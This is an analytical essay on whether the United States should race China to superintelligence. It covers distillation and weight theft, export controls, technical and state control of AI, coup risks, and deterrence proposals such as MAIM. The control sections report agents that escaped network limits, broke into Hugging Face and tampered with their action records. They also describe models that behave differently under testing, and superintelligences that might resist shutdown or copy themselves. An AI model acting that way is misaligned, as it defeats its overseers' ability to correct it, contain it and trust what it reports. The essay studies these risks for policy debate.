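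Chinese researchers read American papers and blog posts, and hear about promising methods through personal contacts. Their labs can also wait to buy specialised training data until it becomes cheaper. Ideas flow the other way too, but according to ChinaTalk, American labs produce far more of them because they can run more experiments. A leader could stop publishing, and if AI systems made most of its discoveries, few people would know enough to pass them on. Its stock of secrets would then grow as fast as its research, which Kokotajlo concluded is necessary for a lasting lead. The leader would find it harder to hide that a breakthrough was possible, and that knowledge alone can save a rival years of trying the wrong things.

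Researchers who move between countries take know-how that isn't in published papers, but for now the movement favours the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much and can offer less compute. There are prominent exceptions, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that more of the top researchers who study in China now stay there. During a fast takeoff, much of what a departing researcher knew would be out of date within weeks, but the general method that had started the takeoff might not be, and one person could remember it.

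In **distillation**, the follower sends an American company's model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. CNAS (2026) explains that this gets around the security of the model files, because the follower doesn't need them, and saves the follower compute, because the American company's chips generate the training data. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic disclosed 16 million such exchanges in February 2026, and that a later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million. American labs now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the amount of data collected this way by 90% to 99%. But Chinese resellers still offer access through foreign intermediaries, and a coding agent's actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

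Distillation would stop if the leader gave outsiders no access to its models. ChinaTalk therefore expects that delaying releases longer would roughly preserve the American lead, because Chinese labs would have to wait just as long for new models to distill. Keeping models internal permanently would be expensive, since selling access helps pay for the chips.

**Theft of model files.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Theft is the only route on this list that works directly on a model the leader has never released, and keeping a model secret makes it more valuable to steal. Parrack warns that the American lead is nearly illusory if China can steal it overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND study for the view that the labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state.

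Even so, a thief with less compute would soon fall behind again unless it could keep stealing newer models. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally good AI. Extending that relationship to a ninefold compute advantage gives about three times the speed. China would start level with the United States but improve the stolen model at about a third of the pace.

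Open release currently spreads mostly Chinese models rather than American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that the United States has no open alternative that matches them on price and performance. Open release also helps Chinese labs keep up with one another. CNAS notes that once one of them has absorbed an American model's abilities, the others can distil those abilities from that lab. Open release would not spread a model that an American lab kept to itself.

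### Human speed and machine speed

Defenders of the race argument reply that all this copying is done by people and would be too slow to keep up with an intelligence explosion. Spies take months to recruit a source, and engineers take months to understand what they've stolen and train a model with it.

Under the ratio formula from the first section, the same delay gives the leader a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose a follower needs three months to obtain and apply each advance. If efficiency doubles every seven months, roughly the recent pace, the leader is only about 1.3 times as efficient as the follower. If it doubles every three weeks, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast, the leader is about 20 times as efficient.

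But as Davidson argued about copied products, a follower with good AI of its own could copy much faster. It could use that AI to break into networks, sort through stolen code and rewrite it for Huawei's chips. If that cut the delay from three months to two weeks, the leader's advantage in the fast case would fall from a factor of 20 to about 1.6. The leader would have better AI for defending its networks but less time to secure them. If training runs still took months, the follower would also have more time.

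China's models in late 2026 are probably close enough to America's for China to copy in this way, but China would have far fewer chips to run its AI spies and engineers on.

### How long will chips stay scarce in China?

Compute is harder to copy than software. American export controls block sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. The most serious bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory beside the processor that supply it with data. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could make in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

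The controls have had many gaps. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports IFP's forecast that Chinese access to compute will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of it on American-designed chips. Chinese companies rent many of these chips in foreign data centres. In January 2026 the US government also began to consider applications to sell China the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, under certain conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

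Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation, both of which would benefit it commercially, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Twelve months is close to ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. A 24-month lead would be harder to achieve because, by IFP's rule, it would require about 170 times China's compute.

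Export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to build their own supply chain. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe how Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't get elsewhere, while DeepSeek does the engineering that makes those chips useful. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. That may weaken the controls in the long run, but however good DeepSeek's software is, the company will still depend on how many chips Huawei can make.

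The compute lead is therefore likely to last for the rest of the decade, but is much less certain after that. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, by the group behind *AI 2027*, concedes that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion did not come until the 2030s. By then China might have enough chips to use its large supply of electricity. People who expect a later takeoff should rely less on today's American lead.

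### Is China running the same race?

A race to superintelligence requires at least two competitors who want to build it, and much of China's policy has a different aim. In written testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan described the government's "AI Plus" initiative as an effort to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, science, education and public services. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the best models and China as betting on adoption, scale and physical systems such as robots.

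These priorities partly reflect limits on what China can do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction Chinese developers have taken to constraints on the industry as well as government policy. A lab without enough chips for the largest models has good reason to build cheaper ones, whatever its goals. China's current emphasis on adoption is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it had more compute or believed an American takeoff was close.

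China also shows signs of interest in superintelligence itself. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap that treats AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

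Neither shows that the Chinese state has begun a crash programme. A technology company has commercial reasons to announce a grand ambition, and Qian argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. The Qiushi essay shows that an authoritative Party outlet takes the danger seriously, which could lead to caution as easily as to a race. The essay does weaken the argument that Beijing regards AI only as a tool for factories. The state could also change course quickly. Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute in one project while American compute stays divided among competing companies. The American advantage would then be smaller than the national totals suggest.

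### Being first with earlier technologies

History gives some support to a strategy of adoption. Michael Faraday, working in Britain, discovered in 1831 how to generate an electric current with a magnet, and London had a public power station in 1882, a few months before Thomas Edison opened his in New York. But by the First World War, the United States and Germany were well ahead of Britain in the electrical industry. Karl Benz patented his car in Germany in 1886, and France was an early leader in production, but American factories soon made most of the world's cars. In 1948 engineers in Manchester ran the first program stored in a computer's own electronic memory, but American companies, above all IBM, came to dominate the computer industry.

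In each case, the country that eventually led had the capital, engineers and customers to use the invention widely, which fits Jeffrey Ding's argument about general-purpose technologies. In computing, secrecy also limited how much British industry could benefit from the country's wartime work. Britain built electronic codebreaking machines during the Second World War but did not reveal them for decades.

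The record is less one-sided than these examples suggest, since Britain both developed the steam engine and led the first Industrial Revolution. The United States now has more compute and capital, while China has more factories, so it is also unclear which country the pattern favours.

AI could break the pattern because, unlike electricity or cars, it might do the research that improves it. Followers had decades to adopt electricity while the technology improved at a human pace. If AI sped up its own development, a leader might make decades' worth of progress before others had reorganised their industries. It might also use AI to speed up adoption at home. Without a fast takeoff, though, progress would stay gradual, and the history of electricity and cars would be a much better guide than the nuclear monopoly or the Spanish conquest of Mexico.

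### Strategy when the answers are uncertain

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built a strategy around these uncertainties in their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for more uneven and limited gains, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is determined to beat the United States at the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

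The case for a race is strongest if superintelligence is coming, copying is hard and China is racing. If copying is easy, a government that funds a breakthrough also helps its rivals build their next model, so security matters more than speed. If AI's gains are limited, adoption probably matters more than a few months' lead. If China isn't racing, an American crash programme could persuade it to start.

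According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's international affairs observatory, Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose the most likely case and then test their policies against more dangerous cases. By that test, protecting model files looks better than a crash programme. Good security is useful whenever American labs have something worth stealing, even if China is not racing. A crash programme is much harder to reverse, and if it drew China into a race, the United States might never learn whether China would have raced anyway.

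## Would the leading state control the AI it had built?

A state would gain little from winning a race to superintelligence if it could not control what it had built. Control has three senses here. Technical control means that people can correct, restrain or shut down the AI. State control means that the government can direct the company that built it. Lawful control means that courts, legislatures and voters can restrain whoever commands the AI.

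The case for racing depends on all three kinds of control. Without technical control, no state has won anything, and without state control, the company holds the power instead of the government. A country could lose lawful control and still dominate its rivals, but the usual reason for wanting the United States to win, that it is a democracy, would no longer apply. Someone who gives each kind of control a 90% chance, assuming the others hold, should give all three together about 73%.

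### How speed weakens technical control

Developers try to keep technical control of an AI system through alignment, which means getting it to pursue the aims they intend. Current training methods make it hard to tell whether they have succeeded. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers reward a system for its behaviour, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. Systems also find unintended ways to earn the reward. Frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, which makes good test results weaker evidence of alignment.

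A fast takeoff leaves less time to test each generation. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes six weeks. If efficiency doubles every four and a half months, as in the timetable that Chan and colleagues start from, the lab's newest system is about 1.2 times as efficient as the tested one when the results arrive. If efficiency doubles every two weeks, the newest system is eight times as efficient, and the results describe a model the lab has already replaced.

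Fewer people would understand the work, too. Chan and colleagues argue that as AI takes over research, human staff lose the chance to notice problems and eventually the expertise to fix them. AI systems could do some of the oversight, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable, and recent models have become harder to oversee.

Each generation also helps to build the next, so a misaligned system could "poison" its successors. A faster takeoff doesn't necessarily involve more generations, but it leaves less time to inspect each one. Suppose superintelligence is 20 generations away and nobody later removes a flaw that inspectors miss. If a serious new flaw gets past them in 1% of generations, the chance that the final system has at least one is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. If haste raises that rate to 5%, the chance is about 64%. By then it might be too late to switch the system off. Rendall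 and colleagues point out that a superintelligence with almost any aim would have a reason to prevent a shutdown, and that it might copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running.

AI could also speed up safety research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem. They add that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give people more time to respond.

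A lab that doubts its AI must also doubt the safety research the AI produces, and people can check that research only at human speed. This limits how much AI can speed up safety research. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast and people do the other 10% at their usual speed, the research goes about five times as fast overall. If people have to do half of the work, it goes less than twice as fast. Safety research would then fall behind any capability research that needed less checking.

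### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Technical control has already failed on a small scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately on security tests began to coordinate. Chan and colleagues report that the agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that this was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

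OpenAI has interrupted its training twice. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its monitoring and tested its research systems for weaknesses. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 20 September, a research model got past the company's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

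In November, OpenAI published its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which deals separately with research, internal use and public release. According to IT之家, models in frontier training no longer have live internet access, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI is also introducing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It expects these measures to slow its releases. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* adds that OpenAI's staff found previously unknown software flaws when they attacked their own research systems to test them.

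The pauses are some evidence that control still works, because people noticed the problem and could stop the training. But the September pause came after a breach, and waiting for a breach would be too late with a system able to hide what it had done. The new safeguards are also unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them hard to construct as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

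Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. These anonymous accounts can't show what share of staff agrees, but they come from people closer to the unreleased models than almost anyone else.

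The employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that this "doesn't make it safe". In a race between states, secrecy protects a lead from copying, but the dangers of training and internal use remain, and fewer outsiders can look for faults.

### Who commands the company?

Control of an AI that reliably followed instructions would depend on whose instructions it followed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, argues that a private developer would by default align its AGI to the chief executive or to the company's governing bodies. A chief executive with such an AI might outwit or ignore the board. If the board kept its authority, power would still rest with the largest shareholders.

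Forethought expects the government to step in before that happens. The government has far more physical force than any company, can monitor the company's work, and could take the company over or threaten to.

That assumes the government notices in time. Labs use new systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that they could automate a substantial part of their research out of outsiders' sight. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would become "embedded assessors". They will be the first inspectors to work inside the company, but they will see only part of what happens there. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and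 that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

A government could have full legal authority over an AI system and still depend on the company's engineers to find out what the system was doing.

### Power without soldiers and officials

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In March 1920, troops seized Berlin and installed a new government, but civil servants refused to work for it, a general strike shut down the city, and the coup collapsed within days. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed in three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building.

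AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. With ten thousand autonomous drones in place of soldiers who might disobey, a general would need the cooperation only of the people who maintain and program the drones. Chan and colleagues write that automating the main functions of a state could reduce the "human buy-in" needed to seize power. They cite Forethought's research on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar.

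That research describes several ways a small group could take over a state. A head of government might replace officials with AI systems that were openly loyal to one person and would carry out illegal orders. The people who trained a military AI system might give it a secret loyalty that stayed hidden until the system was widely used. A few company executives or officials might have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's, and use it to plan a takeover, break into networks and persuade the people whose help they still needed.

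Such a coup would put technical control at risk too. Its leaders would have to give their AI great power quickly and could not easily ask others to check what it was doing, because those people might expose the plot. If the AI had aims of its own, it would have a good opportunity to pursue them.

Some obstacles would remain, since armies still consist mostly of people, and the courts, rival companies and other branches of government might have comparable AI. But that protection weakens as the lead grows, because the advantage that would let a country dominate its rivals would also make it harder for anyone at home to resist whoever held it. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues make a related objection to him, that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States.

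Forethought's note applies this reasoning to the whole world. The first AGI project would have to decide what rules its AI followed and who could change them, and the simplest choice would be to give its own governing board the final say. If the intelligence explosion was then fast, long and concentrated enough, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone could stop it, and so become a de facto world government. It might share its power, but that would be its own choice. A private company would be less likely to get this far than a state's own project, because the company has a government above it. Other countries could still try to restrain a state's project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment.

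The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how fast or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be. It tentatively favours a project run by several democracies under a temporary agreement, which the members would have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Its main concern is autocracy, because going from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while extending representation to all eight billion people multiplies it by only 80. The billions of people left unrepresented might still object.

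An expiry date would also do little to restrain people with sole command of a superintelligence, unless the AI refused to work for them after that date or each member country could block its use. Chan and colleagues suggest related safeguards for governments' own AI, including requiring it to follow the law and publishing the instructions that govern it. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, so they would have to exist before a fast takeoff began.

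### What a chance of failure does to the value of winning

A chance of losing technical control makes victory less valuable, but it doesn't remove the reason to prefer victory to defeat. Let *V* be what a state gains if it wins and keeps control, *L* what it loses if its rival wins and keeps control, and *D* what it loses if the winner's AI escapes control. If control fails with probability *q* whoever wins, then

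$$\text{winning} = (1-q)V - qD, \qquad \text{losing} = -(1-q)L - qD$$

and the difference between them is $(1-q)(V+L)$. A 20% chance of failure therefore takes 20% off what is at stake in coming first. *D* cancels out because an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm every state, including the one that lost the race.

*D* matters again as soon as racing makes failure more likely. Let *V* and *L* both be 100. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning and *q* is 10%, but racing harder would raise *q* to 20%. The state should race harder only if doing so also raises its chance of winning far enough:

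| Loss if control fails (*D*) | Chance of winning needed to justify racing harder |
|---|---|
| 100 | 56% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 500 | 81% |
| 800 | 100% |
| more than 800 | none is high enough |

Someone who thinks defeat by the rival would be as bad as losing control of AI needs only a slightly better chance of winning to justify extra risk of losing control, while someone who thinks losing control could mean extinction may find that even certain victory doesn't justify it. Officials might not weigh the risk this way in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that governments could accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, in the spirit of the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red".

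Winning matters more to a state that is more careful than its rival. With *D* at 500 and a 10% chance of failure whoever wins, the difference between winning and losing is 180. If the rival's chance of failure is 30%, the difference rises to 260, because a win by the careful state also reduces the chance of disaster. This gives a careful state a good reason to want to win, but only if it stays careful while racing. China's published warnings about losing control also give some reason to doubt that Beijing would be much more reckless.

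These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real value of *q*. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more, but that is not an estimate of the chance that people would lose control to it. The calculation also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, unlike the game-theory models of an AI race. Finally, it covers only technical control, so it leaves out the possibility that a small group would seize power in the winning state, in which case that state's own citizens would lose too.

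### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's answer to these dangers is to win a long lead and use part of it for safety work. Suppose that *q* starts at 40%, that every three months of safety work halves it, and that the leader still finishes first as long as it spends no more than its lead. With *V* at 100 and *D* at 500, winning is worth:

| Months of lead spent on safety | Chance that control fails | Value of winning |
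|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | −140 |
| 3 | 20% | −20 |
| 6 | 10% | 40 |
| 12 | 2.5% | 85 |

A longer lead makes victory more valuable only if the state uses the extra months for safety. A state that uses none of its lead this way gets −140 whether it is six months ahead or twelve. The first few months spent on safety add the most value. In practice, using most of the lead would also give the rival a better chance of overtaking, so the leader would probably stop before using all of it.

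The argument assumes that the leading state would choose to use its lead to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because the Trump administration has said it intends to pursue global AI dominance but has shown little concern for alignment. The leading state would also need to recognise when its AI had become safe enough, which is harder if models can detect that they are being tested.

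The companies have already given up some time. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Both delays are short compared with American models' lead of six to nine months over Chinese ones.

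Even short delays hurt the companies, though, because they are also competing with one another. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, say that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that they often make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. The United States may be able to pause for months and stay ahead of China, but a company that pauses alone risks losing its customers to an American rival.

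Altman and Brockman propose common safety standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. They also want limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, because they think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far enough beyond their understanding. Common standards would benefit OpenAI commercially, since they would slow its competitors too.

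The companies would also need a common measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss some kinds of improvement. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because those scores come from the company's internal code. A company that paused at an agreed threshold would have no reliable way to tell whether its competitors had stopped there too.

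## What would rival states do while one of them raced ahead?

If a state feared that a rival was about to gain lasting dominance through AI, it could race to catch up, steal the rival's work, sabotage or attack its data centres, or offer to stop if the rival stopped too. The case for racing depends on none of these responses keeping the leader from winning.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two main assumptions behind the race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, each nuclear power has reason to treat a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It would have to act before the rival finished, because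 afterwards it could do nothing.

A rival that fears permanent subjection might see a limited attack with cyberweapons or conventional missiles as less dangerous. It could also steal the research and keep pace, which would eliminate the leader's advantage. If the leader made theft impossible, the rival would have more reason to attack. Strict security would also concentrate the work in a few places, which would be easier to destroy.

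Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out and reject them all:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then, they argue, the leader would have no reason to race.
- The leader might hide its progress. They think this unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity, equipment and staff.
- The rival might expect to win, and so prefer racing to fighting. But that implies a race so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

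Their answer to the first possibility is too quick. A government might race because it expects its rival to recognize the threat later, or because it wants dominance for its own sake. Rendall and colleagues think officials may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence, which makes a preventive war less likely for now.

The dilemma is also less strict than it looks, because theft can partly succeed. On the estimates given earlier, China could steal an American model but then improve it at only about a third of the American pace. It would still have some reason to attack, but less than if it had stolen nothing.

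The least certain step is the attack, because a rational state would also weigh the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a state sees a 30% chance that its rival will dominate it, and believes attacking would halve that chance. If it considers domination and nuclear war equally bad, it should attack only if the attack carries less than a 15% risk of nuclear war. A state that trusted its nuclear deterrent to survive would consider domination much less likely and have less reason to attack.

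There is little evidence of what states would do. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, but its players had nothing to lose. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

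### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues set out three risks of a race. The first is that the United States could lose, perhaps to China after American talk of a race pushed it to compete.

The second is war, which could come without any deliberate plan to stop a rival's project. A race would speed up the automation of armed forces and give leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A state falling behind might even let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but not AI capability, so both sides might expect to win a war. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its systems. And because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, a race would raise the stakes in the dispute over the island, which could already lead to war.

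The third risk, loss of control, is the only one that would leave every state worse off. A race makes loss of control more likely by diverting time and money from safety research and by discouraging the United States and China from cooperating on that research. Rendall and colleagues also warn of the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several developers decide separately whether a system is safe and the least cautious one determines the outcome. If five developers judge independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 41%.

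Racing harder makes a state less likely to be defeated, but it raises the risks of war and loss of control. Holding back while the rival races anyway lowers those risks but makes defeat more likely, so a state's choice depends largely on whether it can influence what its rival does.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think threats of sabotage could restrain both sides, because a state that expected its rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance would have little reason to make one.

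Rivals would begin by spying on a threatening project and covertly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, they would escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that to keep such a regime stable, states should tell one another how they would escalate, discuss which projects they would not tolerate, and allow some inspection of large data centres. States should also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as temporary and hope it would prevent the most dangerous projects for some years, until states could agree on a system of verification.

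The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. Nuclear weapons deter because a state that is attacked can still retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state strikes first to stop a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison also exposes a weakness, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while China and the United States both have them.

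In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Mazarr objects that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this condition. Mazarr had earlier criticised the proposal with two colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Wildeford and Delaney made a similar case in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, listing seven features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks or may lack. Most of the criticism concerns visibility, red lines, escalation and the effect of sabotage.

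### Seeing a bid for dominance

A state has to know what its rival is doing before it can respond. Radar can detect a missile attack, but the most important AI progress happens inside a company's computers. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. Later events support this claim. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only put the company's speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

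False alarms are a particular danger because real bids for dominance would be rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has begun one. If spies would detect a real bid 90% of the time, and would wrongly report one 10% of the time when there was none, only about a third of their alarms would be correct. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually attack a project that posed no immediate threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that such uncertainty would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

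Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would reduce the problem. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger. But MAIM's threats are safe only once states can see what their rivals are doing, and they expect those threats to persuade states to allow that transparency. The early years of the regime would therefore be the most dangerous.

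### Where the red line lies

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, the launch of a nuclear weapon. But AI improves step by step, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could keep advancing in increments too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at "intelligence recursion", AI research and development that runs without human involvement.

This would be hard to apply. By August 2026, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only broad human oversight. That is well short of full autonomy, but nobody has said whether 60% or 90% would justify sabotage. A company could also avoid being classed as fully autonomous by keeping a few people nominally involved.

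Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without exact limits. The United States has suggested that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no state has used a cyberattack to bring down the American grid. Their argument is sound for sudden, visible acts such as taking down a grid, but weaker for a percentage that rises from month to month, since the two governments might interpret the same figure differently.

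David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, objects that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time at months or years. Chan and colleagues calculated that progress would take 17 months to reach ten times its starting pace, which would give a rival enough time to act if it noticed near the beginning.

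### What sabotage would achieve

Sabotage might only delay a project, because its owner could rebuild the data centres or move the training elsewhere, but delay matters a great deal in a fast takeoff. If efficiency doubles every month, a three-month delay leaves the leader with an eighth of the efficiency it would have had, and a follower six months behind would need two such delays to catch up. The leader could sabotage the follower too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), see this mutual slowing as a reason to prefer deterrence to a race, although they doubt that it could stop progress permanently.

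Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make a more serious objection. A state that gives up its programme under threat loses roughly as much as it would if the programme were sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage. If it reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked, it might be able to block their attacks altogether.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. Such a state would have to spend money and effort on protection instead of research. It might also avoid the most provocative methods, such as intelligence recursion. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least have clear evidence of its intentions. This defence changes MAIM's purpose to slowing a determined state and revealing its aims, without necessarily deterring it. Everyone would then be closer to war.

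### Sabotage and escalation

Mazarr says that neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are less drastic, but Wildeford and Delaney note that they could still provoke nuclear retaliation under the 2018 American nuclear policy. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation, in which case their threat of sabotage is not credible.

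Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand what is at stake. They consider a bid for total dominance the real act of aggression and sabotage a form of self-defence. They say frontier AI is easy to disrupt for now because its data centres are too large and hot to put underground, security at most labs is lax, and the chip supply depends on a few fragile links.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that these weaknesses might not last, because better surveillance and cyberdefence could make covert sabotage impossible. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, and states would lose the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, which are supposed to give both sides time to back down.

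Security can also undermine MAIM, because a lab that protects its models from spies and terrorists makes them harder for a rival state to sabotage. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that stealing a model is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between states. If so, the security that advocates of a race want would remove one of the rival's peaceful options.

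### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Above all, each would make its infrastructure and society harder to disrupt, partly by hiding, dispersing and defending data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

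Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with no single moment that offers total dominance. If he is right, neither side needs to strike first, and promises of restraint carry little risk. In a fast takeoff, restraint would protect the leader while it pulled ahead, and a promise not to interfere would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. Hidden and dispersed data centres would also make it harder for inspectors to verify an agreement to stop.

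### The first model of an AI race

Whether a state races or holds back depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first well-known mathematical model of this problem for AI. In the model, *n* teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking more risk. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

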